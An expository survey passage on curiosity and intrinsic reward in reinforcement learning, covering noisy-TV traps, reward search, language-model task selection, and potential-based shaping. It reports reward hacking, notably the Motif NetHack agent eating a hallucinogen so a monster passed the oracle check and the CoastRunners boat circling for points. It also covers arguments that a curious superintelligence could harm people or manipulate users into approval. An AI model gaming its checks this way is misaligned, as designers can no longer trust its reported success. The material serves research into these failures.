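In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a car through mazes to rob banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze through the side of the screen, and this randomness, which is part of the original game, can trap an agent. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting what it could influence kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite. When the researchers subtracted the predicted noise from its reward, it stopped and explored more of the maze. Most of the other methods they tried also avoided the trap but did not explore especially well.

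Subtraction works only if the estimate of the noise is good. In a MiniGrid experiment with a small training penalty for high predicted variance, one copy of the agent reached 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. With a penalty ten times larger, it reached 85 without the television and 5 with it, because the network predicted too little noise and the television became rewarding again. Predictions of variance are also least reliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent most needs them. If the network predicts too much noise there, the agent may avoid something it could have learned.

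This sensitivity may help explain why the method did badly in Hou and colleagues' car experiment, where it covered 33 percent of the possible positions and speeds without noise and 13 percent with it. Bhaskara and Wang did not include the method in their grid, although their critic is closely related to it. Both methods subtract an estimate of the error that will remain, but the critic learns from errors measured after each update, when the model has already learned part of what it can.

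### Lessons that are not worth learning

These methods help an agent tell what it can learn from what it cannot, but they do not measure whether what it learns is useful. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, even the learnable half consists of arbitrary pixel patterns, and the best agent memorises them most accurately. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that some of what a model learns may never help with the task. Some designers reward improvement in skill rather than in prediction. *Subjective functions* calls this competence progress. It avoids noisy sensory errors, but an agent can also get better at a useless skill.

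A signed progress reward limits the harm from a single trivial event. The tune brings a total reward of at most τ, the intrinsic weight, and the agent's interest then fades as fast as its value estimates can adjust. But the limit applies to each event separately, so an agent with enough trivial events can keep earning intrinsic reward.

If each of 10,000 codes on a keypad played its own fixed tune, and the agent could enter a code in one step, it would earn 0.1τ per step by trying a new code every time. With γ = 0.99, this is worth about 10τ, compared with 0.92τ for playing one tune repeatedly. Making the monkey cry every 14 steps is worth about 6.7R, where R is the extrinsic reward for each cry, so the keypad becomes the better choice once τ exceeds about 0.67R. The codes would eventually run out, but a reward 10,000 steps away has almost no value at this discount factor, so the agent would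 behave much as if the supply were endless. It would also still have something to learn if it went through the codes again.

If the tunes followed a common rule, the agent could learn it and later tunes would bring little reward. Because the tunes differ arbitrarily, learning one does not help the agent predict the next, so the reward stays high. If the keypad played a random tune every time, regardless of the code, it would be as unpredictable as a noisy television, and a reward based on an accurate measure of learning progress would soon fall to zero. Assigning each code its own random tune makes the tunes learnable but no more useful. To keep the agent away from the keypad, its designers need a way to judge which learnable things matter.

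## Who decides which events are interesting

Habituation and learning progress help an agent decide when to stop attending to an event, but not whether the event deserved attention. To determine which events are interesting, designers can list them in advance, search for a reward function that makes agents do well, or ask a language model.

### A list written in advance

Chentanez and colleagues chose the interesting events in the playroom themselves, hardwiring changes in light and sound as salient. They meant this list to be independent of any task and to suit many environments.

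Such a list limits what the agent can become interested in. If the designers had left out sound, the agent would have received no intrinsic reward for the music, the bell or the monkey, and it would have built no options for them. It would have had to find most of the fourteen-step sequence by chance. The agent could not have corrected the omission through experience, because it cannot add to the list.

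A list can also include trivial events. The keypad with its 10,000 tunes and the lamps that light up in random colours both produce changes in sound or light, so the playroom agent would treat them as salient. The designers could exclude these events only if they had foreseen them. Brightness and loudness are easy to sense, but they are weak evidence of whether a skill will be useful.

*Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) places early agents of this kind between those with a hand-designed reward and those whose reward comes from an algorithm. A general rule turns surprise into reward, but a person decides which events it applies to.

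### Searching for a reward function

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, proposed judging a reward function by its results. The designers first decide how to score an agent's whole life, and they call this score its fitness. They then try many reward functions and keep the one whose agents score best:

r* = arg maxᵣ E[ F(h) ]

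Here r is a candidate reward function, h is everything that happens to an agent that learns from r, and F(h) is the agent's fitness. E is the average over the range of worlds in which the designers want the agent to do well. To estimate this average for one candidate, the researchers put an untrained agent in a randomly drawn world, let it learn from that reward for a lifetime, and recorded its fitness. They repeated this in many worlds.

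The candidate rewards always include the fitness measure itself, so the best candidate does at least as well, on average, as rewarding the agent for exactly what the designers want.

The first experiment used a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the food was available for one step and then escaped. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, which assigned different numbers to combinations of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps but found no food in the boxes for the first 10,000.

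The best reward function in that version gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry just after opening a box, and −0.05 for being hungry at any other time. Opening an empty box was therefore worth 0.04 more than doing anything else. Agents with this reward played with the boxes during the first half of their lives, so they already knew how to reach and open them when the food arrived. They ate more than agents with the best reward based on eating alone.

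Someone who watched only the first half might think the agent was fixated, because it kept opening empty boxes. The reward for opening a box also never faded. Singh and colleagues point out that a temporary bonus would have helped only if it had lasted long enough to keep the agent opening boxes until the food came. Persistence was useful in this world, although Barto and Şimşek had treated it as a fault in 2005.

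Some of the rejected reward functions produced something like fixation. Their agents kept both boxes open even more of the time than the best agents did, but did not take the time to eat. The search eliminated these reward functions because they led to low fitness. Habituation would have weakened the useful play along with the fixation.

In the second experiment, the agent lived in three short dead-end corridors. There was a worm at the end of one of them, and whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could not see a worm until it reached it. The candidate reward functions had the form

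r = β₁ · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action it took two steps ago earns 0.5β₂, and one it took 100 steps ago earns 0.99β₂. The table gives averages over 200 worlds.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
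| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent with the designers' goal did much worse than one that moved at random. Its model of the world could not track where the worm might be, so the agent expected food where it had eaten before and got stuck. An agent can therefore become fixated without any intrinsic reward.

Under the best reward function, the agent became more interested in an action the longer it went without taking it. This suited a world where the food kept moving. But in Metoyer's door-and-key puzzle, returning interest led agents to pick up the same objects over and over. Whether returning interest helps therefore depends on the world and on how the agent learns.

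### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) explains why an agent may serve its designers better by pursuing a different goal from theirs. An agent with limited foresight or a poor model of the world may be unable to pursue the designers' goal well. A different reward can make up for the limitation, and the best reward depends on the limitation.

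They returned to the three corridors, let the agent see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Rewarding actions that the agent had not taken recently helped at intermediate depths, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have. It did not help an agent that could not plan at all, or one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to find a route to the worm from anywhere.

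Another world contained a dark room where the agent could not tell two neighbouring squares apart. When it was rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. It ate about 0.014 worms per step. With the best reward function, it walked around the room and ate 0.0895 per step, close to the 0.0903 eaten by the best possible agent that avoids the room.

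That reward function included a large penalty for going where the agent's model was persistently wrong, and a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. Many curious agents are instead rewarded for prediction error. The penalty worked because this agent could never learn to model the dark room, however often it went in. The researchers averaged the errors over time so that those caused by chance, such as the one move in ten that failed, would largely cancel out.

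The same reward function also worked in a new world, where a fan blew the agent away from the food. There the agent ate 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.034 for an agent rewarded only for eating and 0.083 for the best possible agent.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designers' own. If they are right, designers should not keep an intrinsic reward just because it once helped. As the agent improves, the reward may stop helping but could still distract it.

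### What a search needs from its designers

Trying every candidate reward function is practical only in very small problems. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) notes that the exhaustive search in the original work does not scale. Later methods improve a single reward function in small steps. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) does this during the agent's lifetime. Dabney and Barto began with random penalties in a three-room maze and reached a good reward function after 25 rounds of improvement.

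They also tested a reward that seems sensible. In each state, the agent received the value that the state would have for an agent that already knew the best route to the goal. This did no better than the random penalties. The agent spent much of its time at one square away from the goal, apparently because it had found a loop of states in which it kept receiving reward.

A search can catch such mistakes only if the designers can measure what they want. If they want skills for tasks that nobody has set yet, as in the playroom, they can only score reward functions on tasks they have thought of and hope that later tasks are similar.

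Researchers also decide what the reward can depend on. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a search chose the reward values, but opening boxes could become rewarding only because the researchers had let the reward depend on whether a box was open.

### Asking a language model

Language models learn from human writing, including writing about what people find interesting or dull. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses this knowledge to choose tasks for an agent. The aim is to avoid tasks that the agent can learn but that add little to its abilities, such as repeatedly rearranging silverware in slightly new ways, which has the same problem as the keypad.

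OMNI gives each task a weight based on how quickly the agent's success rate is changing. It then asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting to learn next, given what the agent can already do. It multiplies the weight of each task the model labels boring by 0.001, and picks tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They used 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 boring variations (such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood), and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 percent of the time. The table gives medians over ten runs.

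| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Interesting tasks learned | All tasks learned | Success rate on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| By learning progress and a language model | 14 | 82 | 78% |

The agent that mostly skipped the boring tasks also learned more of them, probably because an agent that can make a stone pickaxe can easily collect more wood. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, adding the language model raised the number of tasks learned out of 1,364 from 4 to 8.

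These results show that the language model's judgments of what was boring largely matched the researchers'. OMNI did almost as well as a version that used a hand-built oracle instead of the model. It also handled boring tasks that combined or renamed the interesting ones. But most people would readily agree that collecting four pieces of wood is much like collecting three, and the experiments do not test cases where people would disagree or where a task that seems dull later turns out to matter.

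The fixed penalty also works less well when there are very many boring tasks. If every learnable task showed equal progress, the 15 interesting tasks in Crafter would get 14 percent of the training without the penalty and over 99 percent with it. Adding the keypad's 10,000 codes would reduce that share to about 60 percent, and adding a million codes would reduce it to less than 2 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. GPT-4 proposed tasks, such as slicing a potato, and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them and earned its reward. The agent learned more tasks than agents that practised randomly generated ones. However, many of the random tasks were too hard, so the advantage may have come as much from choosing easier tasks as from choosing more interesting ones.

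In a follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also writes the code for new environments. The model cannot process every earlier task at once, so it receives only a few related ones when it generates a new task. The system then compares the new task with the most similar ones in its archive to check again whether it is interesting.

OMNI's agents earn reward for completing their assigned task, with no extra reward for interesting tasks. If the model wrongly classifies a dull task as interesting, the agent wastes some practice on it but cannot choose to stay with it.

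### An agent that hallucinated its goal

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, put a language model's preferences into the reward itself. They showed Llama 2 pairs of messages from NetHack, a dungeon game, and asked which it preferred. They then trained a network to score individual messages so that the scores matched these preferences. If two messages score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance of preferring the first is

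e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

A message that scores 2 should therefore beat one that scores 1 about 73 percent of the time. Scores below a threshold count as zero. The agent's intrinsic reward is the score divided by Nᵝ, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game and β controls how fast the reward fades. This habituation restarts with each game, and the researchers included it partly to keep the agent from "getting fixated on objects with which it cannot interact".

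An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also killed more monsters and survived longer. Many of the messages that the language model rated highest concerned exploration, such as "The door opens", so the agent was rewarded for steps that usually lead to something new as well as for the discovery itself.

Klissarov and colleagues then combined this reward with a task. The agent received 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations, but the agent succeeded in about 30 percent of games. It almost never went past the first level, though. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, then killed it and ate the corpse. It then stayed near another monster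 without attacking until the hallucination made that monster look like the oracle. The software that checked for the oracle counted this as completing the task.

The loophole was in the task's reward, but an agent trained on that reward alone did not find it. Adding the intrinsic reward apparently gave the agent the survival skills it needed to exploit it. The researchers call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward led to acceptable behaviour by itself. Designers who tested the two rewards separately would have missed the problem.

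When the researchers reworded the prompt to Llama 2 without changing its meaning much, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The two prompts produced similar results on the game-score task. Prompts are easier to read than a table of reward values, but reading these two did not reveal which behaviour each would produce.

Designers can still steer the agent in a general direction. A prompt that favoured combat increased kills by 150 percent. However, the most rewarded messages included "You miss the newt", so the agent was also rewarded for fighting badly.

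### Whether a curious AI would preserve people

In 2023 Elon Musk proposed that curiosity could make a very powerful AI safe. His new company, xAI, would build a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe. He expected it to be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He called this the best plan he could come up with, and preferred it to programming morality into an AI, which would require deciding whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI taught to be good might become the opposite.

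The blogger Scott Alexander quotes Musk's statement at length in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He shares the concern about imposing one group's values, but argues that a maximally curious AI would not be safe. He notes that scientists are curious about fruit flies and usually harm the ones they study. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also be able to learn from simulated people with fewer resources than from real ones.

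Alexander adds that even an AI interested in human happiness would eventually learn what it wanted to know and move on. Research on small agents supports this objection most directly. If an agent's reward comes from learning progress, a finite subject can provide only a finite amount of reward, so the agent would eventually lose interest in people through the same habituation that ends its interest in a light switch.

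Removing habituation would create a different problem, because an agent that never tires of surprise may prefer a television showing static. Alexander similarly writes that random noise is more complex than human beings by some formal definitions of complexity.

Musk's supporters could answer that an AI might never run out of things to learn from people, since they keep inventing things and changing their minds. But this would give the AI a reason to preserve whatever remains informative, which might not include anyone's freedom or comfort.

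The comparison with Mars is also too easy a test, because a powerful AI would compare people with everything else it could do with the same resources, not just with an empty planet. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

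A forum post, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, observes that people usually care about truth because it helps them make useful predictions. They use their other goals to judge which truths are worth having. An AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no other goals to judge by.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could reliably build the AI that Musk described. Many goals can produce behaviour that looks curious in training. An AI whose goal was to know the position of every atom might explore at first, then destroy the solar system because empty space is easier to know completely. He would prefer an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

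Alexander concedes that his scenarios are "a bit overdramatic", and we cannot predict what a superintelligent system would do from experiments with grid worlds and Atari games. But those experiments give little support to Musk's assumption that curiosity would stay focused on one subject.

### Choosing among bad reward functions

A designer might instead adjust the reward as problems appear. In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton suggested something like this for agents that learn mainly from experience. The reward would combine many measurements of the world, and user feedback would determine how to combine them.

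Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, objects that choosing among reward functions does not help if all of them are bad. Suppose the reward can draw on 100 measurements, such as a user's body mass index or a company's profits. Weighting these differently gives countless reward functions, a range of choices Byrnes calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". A sufficiently capable agent might maximise each of them in a harmful way, for instance by forcing the user to exercise.

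He thinks using the user's approval as the only reward would not solve the problem, because the agent could pressure or manipulate the user into approving.

The objection also limits what the optimal reward framework can guarantee. The best candidate reward function does at least as well as the designers' own measure, but only when judged by that measure. If the measure has a loophole, the search may favour reward functions that lead agents to exploit it. If Klissarov and colleagues had chosen between their prompts by counting how often the software reported success, they might have selected the agent that hallucinated.

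Byrnes's argument depends on the claim that every candidate reward function is bad, which is not true in the small worlds where researchers have tested these searches. Singh and colleagues only wanted their agents to eat more, and they found reward functions that achieved this. Byrnes is concerned with much more capable agents, which could find harmful strategies that a box-opening agent could not. The designers of these more capable agents also want things that are harder to measure than how much an agent eats.

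He expects designers will need trial and error to set the strength of each drive, since human drives cause trouble when very strong or very weak. But he thinks researchers first need a theory that identifies a family of reward functions with at least some good members. He takes human social instincts as evidence that such reward functions exist, although nobody yet knows how to write one as code. Testing them would also be hard, because an agent might learn to care about the other AIs in its training environment and remain indifferent to people.

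## Keeping the designers' objective in force

Suppose the designers do have a measure they trust, such as the number of times the monkey cries. If they add intrinsic reward to it, the policy that maximises the sum may perform poorly on the task. Fixation can then be correct behaviour under the wrong objective, and more learning will not remove it, although more learning does correct outdated values.

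*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) analyses an example in DoorKey, a puzzle where an agent unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The agent also earns a bonus at every step, equal to the intrinsic weight τ divided by the number of times it has been on its current tile in that episode. With τ = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent that has just stepped onto a new tile can stand still for one step and earn 0.025 / 2 = 0.0125. Delaying the goal by one step reduces its discounted reward by at most 1 − 0.995 = 0.005, so the agent earns more by pausing than by walking straight to the goal.

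### The boat that never finished the race

The same thing happens with rewards unrelated to curiosity. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

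The boat and the light switch are both cases of reward misspecification, since each agent collects a reward that its designers mistook for a sign of something else. But the boat's three targets give the same reward on every lap, so a designer who noticed the lagoon could have worked out before training that circling would score well. The playroom agent's reward for the switch fades as the agent learns and can return in a new state, so a designer who checks the reward only at the start of training has not checked the rewards the agent will receive later.

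Even fixed rewards are hard to get right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to stay fed for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants had to choose just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, yet 53 percent wrote a reward function whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout.

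One participant assigned a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Each number looks sensible by itself, but the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 each time and avoiding the risk of a long walk back while hungry and thirsty. Most participants had judged how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up.

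Trial and error is also an unreliable way to set the size of a bonus. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions in the same kind of world and ranked them by how well agents did the task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (correlation 0.07). An intrinsic weight that causes no trouble for one agent may therefore cause fixation in another that differs only in its discount factor.

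### Switching the bonus off

The simplest protection, proposed by Barto and Şimşek, is to make intrinsic reward temporary or confine it to a developmental phase. Once that reward ends, the agent again faces the problem its designers set, but it may still fail to solve it, or may lose what it learned while it was receiving the bonus.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested gradually phasing out the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. They used a random network distillation bonus whose weight fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first half of training. Across 20 runs, the agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. They finished below agents that kept the full bonus throughout, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

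Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) got better results with a less drastic schedule. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, they lowered the weight of the same kind of bonus to a preset minimum while agents learned 61 Atari games. Over the full set of games, this worked better than a constant weight. In the games where curiosity helps most, the two schedules had similar average scores, 384 and 385, on a scale that compares each agent with one trained on the task alone. Both averages are uncertain enough that the true difference could be large. Still, the results suggest that removing a bonus is riskier than reducing it, at least in a game where the agent may need the bonus to keep finding rewards.

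A fixed schedule also requires the designer to know in advance when exploration will stop being useful. If the bonus ends too early, the agent may not have found the task's reward. If it ends too late, the agent spends the extra time on the wrong objective.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to guide an agent permanently without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential and written Φ. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

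F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it enters a state with a high potential and pays when it leaves. The method is called potential-based reward shaping.

An experiment with a simulated bicycle shows why an agent should lose reward when it leaves a state it was rewarded for reaching. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the experiment, which Randløv and Alstrøm ran in 1998. The agent learned to ride the bicycle and received extra reward for progress toward a goal, but it rode in circles to collect that reward repeatedly.

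Suppose a loop has three states, A, B and C, and C is closest to the goal. One designer gives a reward of 1 for each move toward C and nothing for the move back to A. Another uses potentials of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C. With γ = 0.9, the agent receives the following rewards.

| Move | Reward for progress | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
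| C to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| One loop from A, discounted | 1.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0 |
| Endless loops from A, discounted | about 7 | 0 |

Two of the three moves still earn a positive potential-based reward, so the agent gets a hint about which way to go. But the third earns a negative reward that cancels those gains, so circling earns nothing overall.

If the agent starts at B, where the potential is 1, circling forever gives a total shaping reward of −1. Standing still at B gives −0.1 per step, which also adds up to −1 after discounting. In general, if the potentials are bounded, every endless route from a state s has a total shaping reward of −Φ(s). Since this total is the same whatever the agent does, it cannot change how policies rank.

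The light switch works the same way. If the lit room has a potential of 1 and the dark room 0, with γ = 0.99, turning the light on gives a reward of 0.99 and turning it off gives −1. The discounted total for turning it on and then off is 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, whereas the playroom agent received intrinsic reward for both actions.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of shaping reward, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may still be able to use another form safely.

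The theorem covers the best policies, not how an agent behaves while it learns. If an agent learns its values in a table and chooses actions by comparing their values, shaping has the same effect as starting each value at the potential of its state. The agent can therefore begin with a mistaken preference for the switch and need many steps to lose it.

### Bonuses that depend on history

The original theorem does not cover rewards for surprise, because it requires a potential that is fixed and depends only on the state. In the playroom, the reward for turning on the light fades with repetition, even though the room goes from the same dark state to the same lit state each time the agent flicks the switch. No fixed potential over the room's states can produce that fading reward.

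In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko showed that potentials may change during learning if the agent uses the same value for a state's potential when it leaves as when it entered. Suppose the lit room's potential is 1 when the agent enters and falls to 0.6 before it leaves. If the agent loses only 0.6 on leaving, it gains 0.4 overall before discounting, and looping may become worthwhile again. If it loses the original 1, the two amounts cancel.

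Bahrpeyma points out that modern agents can easily break this rule because they store past experience and train on it later. If an agent recalculates the potential of the state it entered but uses an old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current potentials avoids the error, but each revision of the potentials then slightly changes the problem the agent is solving. When the potential depends on what the agent has learned, the guarantee holds only if that learning counts as part of the state, so it does not automatically extend to the designers' original task.

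An agent that finishes a game in the lit room never receives the penalty for leaving it, so it has a reason to end the game there. The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, adapted the idea to curiosity. Their method gives each bonus as usual, then subtracts them all at the last step of the episode, adjusting for discounting. The discounted total is therefore zero, so no policy can gain from the bonuses. The method works for any bonus that does not depend on the agent's later actions, which includes most rewards for surprise and novelty.

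The agent still has a reason to explore, because it takes time to learn about the final charge, and until then the bonuses draw it toward new places. In effect, the designers rely on the agent to overvalue the bonuses for long enough to find the task's reward.

The later study by Forbes and colleagues also tried taking each bonus back after a fixed delay. The table gives the average number of steps per episode in DoorKey after training with the bonus that rewarded standing still. An episode could last up to 640 steps, so an average near 635 means the agent had not learned to reach the goal.

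| When the agent pays back the bonus | Bonus unchanged | Average bonus subtracted first |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.0 | not tested |
| At the end of the episode | 634.7 | 51.2 |
| After 10 steps | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| After 1 step | 35.7 | 37.5 |

An agent with no bonus averaged 634.8 steps. The ordinary bonus therefore got the agent to the goal, but slowly, and repaying the bonus after one or ten steps removed most of the delay. With a ten-step wait, the agent also learned faster, settling on its final policy after about 1.2 million steps rather than 6.1 million.

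Repayment at the end of an episode failed completely unless the researchers first subtracted the average bonus. Without this step, the agent earns small bonuses throughout the episode and then takes a large loss at the end, so it may learn to assign a low value to the last part of the episode, which is where the goal is in DoorKey.

### Keeping the part of a bonus that does no harm

Long episodes cause a worse problem. Later rewards are discounted more, so the final penalty has to be larger than the bonus it cancels. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a final penalty of about 2.7 in a 100-step episode and about 23,000 in a 1,000-step episode.

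When Forbes and colleagues tried repayment at the end of the episode in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent never scored a point. They ran each version only once, but the result is plausible given the size of the charges. Repayment after one step worked better, though over ten runs the agent still scored significantly lower than it did with the ordinary bonus. The methods protected the objective but removed much of the help the agent needed.

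The researchers concluded that these methods were too strict. Intrinsic reward can differ between actions and still preserve the best policies, as long as it leaves the good actions ahead of the bad ones. Their new method, ADOPS, estimates task value and intrinsic value separately, and changes a bonus only when that bonus would put a bad action ahead of a good one.

Suppose the agent's current policy has a task value of 5 in some state, and a certain action has a task value of only 4.8 but an intrinsic value 0.5 above the policy's average there. The action's total value would be 0.3 higher than the policy's, so ADOPS lowers the action's bonus by slightly more than 0.3. If the intrinsic advantage were only 0.1, the action's total value would already be lower than the policy's, and ADOPS would leave the bonus unchanged. When an action is at least as good as the current policy for the task,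 ADOPS can only raise its bonus.

Because early value estimates are poor, one version of ADOPS introduced its corrections gradually. It scored significantly higher in Montezuma's Revenge than the ordinary bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs each). All versions of ADOPS clearly beat the three older ways of protecting the objective. However, the evidence comes from one game and one kind of curiosity, and the proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that settles on a stable policy.

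The rule may not prevent fixation before the agent finds any task reward. At that stage, the agent may estimate that every action is worth 0 for the task. By that estimate, no action is worse than the current policy, so ADOPS lowers no bonus. This lets the agent explore, but it would also let the agent stay in front of a noisy TV.

### Treating knowledge as part of the state

A different approach treats what an agent knows as part of its situation. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which each state combines the agent's physical situation with everything it has observed. An agent that learns the layout of a maze has therefore moved to a new state, even if it ends up on the square where it began.

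They divide the value of such a state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet. The value of information is how much the agent's observations add to the reward it can expect. Watching random channels may give an agent plenty of information, but that information has no value if it cannot help the agent earn more reward. On this account, a curiosity bonus leads to fixation when it depends on the amount of information rather than its value.

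Lidayan and colleagues prove that even a potential that depends on the agent's whole history never changes which learning algorithm is best for a given range of tasks. They tested this on a program that learns how to learn. In each task, a learner had ten pulls on two arms, one of which gave a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. They first gave the program a bonus for every pull on whichever arm had been the first to give a reward. This bonus produced learners that stuck to that arm even when it was the worse one. When they used the number of such pulls as a potential instead, the program found good learners sooner and still arrived at the best strategy.

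This result concerns the choice of a learning algorithm. For an ordinary agent to end up with a good policy, the potential must also have an upper limit and never fall during training. Within an episode, all the potentials cancel except the first and the last, so a policy can gain from the bonus only by raising the potential before the episode ends. Because the potential never falls and cannot pass its limit, its increases eventually become negligible, and the bonus can no longer favour a policy that is noticeably worse for the task.

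In one example, a machine has 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has tried them all receives a bonus of 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 at every step, whichever lever it pulls. In the experiment, this agent tried more levers than one without a bonus and then settled on the rewarding lever. A third agent, which received a bonus for varying its recent pulls, kept leaving the rewarding lever because it could always earn more bonus by trying others.

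The researchers also used Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach a flag. The agent loses 1 point at every step until it gets there. A bonus for being far from the bottom helped it climb early in training, but it then learned to avoid the flag so that it could keep collecting the bonus. Using the car's current distance from the bottom as an ordinary potential removed this incentive but did not help the agent learn. When the bonus was instead based on the greatest distance so far, smoothed over training, the agent reached the flag sooner and did not exploit the bonus.

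The same method could make it safe to reward surprise. Lidayan and colleagues suggest testing the agent on a fixed set of cases and using its best prediction accuracy so far as the potential. Watching a noisy TV cannot raise that accuracy indefinitely. A second potential, based on the errors of a model that stays fixed during each episode, could still draw the agent toward unfamiliar places without rewarding it for staying there.

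They object to taking bonuses back at the end of each episode, because what the agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next. But their guarantee for ordinary agents sets no deadline for the bonus to stop mattering, so an agent could still play a great many of the keypad's 10,000 tunes before it does.

### Letting task results set the weight

Chen and colleagues adjust the weight during training by checking whether curiosity reduces the agent's task reward. They require the policy that learns from both rewards to earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. Since they don't know how much that best policy would earn, they train a second policy on task reward only and compare the two.

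The mixed policy learns from

(1 + a) · (task reward) + (intrinsic reward)

where a is a number that the method keeps adjusting. In simplified form, the adjustment is

a ← a − b · [ (task return of the mixed policy) − (task return of the task-only policy) ]

and b sets the size of each change. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.05. If the mixed policy earns 8 and the task-only policy earns 10, a rises by 0.1, and the weight on the task goes from 1.5 to 1.6. Intrinsic reward then matters less by comparison. If the mixed policy earns more, a falls and curiosity gains influence.

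The researchers first tested this in a small world with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where dots appeared in new random places every episode. The dots distracted the ordinary curious agent, which did worse than an agent without curiosity. The adjusted agent did slightly better than both. Its weight on the task fell at first, stopped falling once the agent found the goal, and later rose.

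The researchers then compared methods across the 61 Atari games by estimating the chance that a run with one method would beat a run with another. Ordinary curiosity had a 49 percent chance of beating training on the task alone, so on average it didn't help. The adjusted version had a 65 percent chance of beating training on the task alone and a 59 percent chance of beating the schedule that steadily lowered the bonus.

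Part of the advantage probably comes from timing. In most games the method shifted toward the task as training went on, but in Carnival it gave curiosity more influence late in training, and the score jumped. A schedule that only lowers the bonus could not have done this. The researchers also tried several constant weights in some games, and none worked consistently well.

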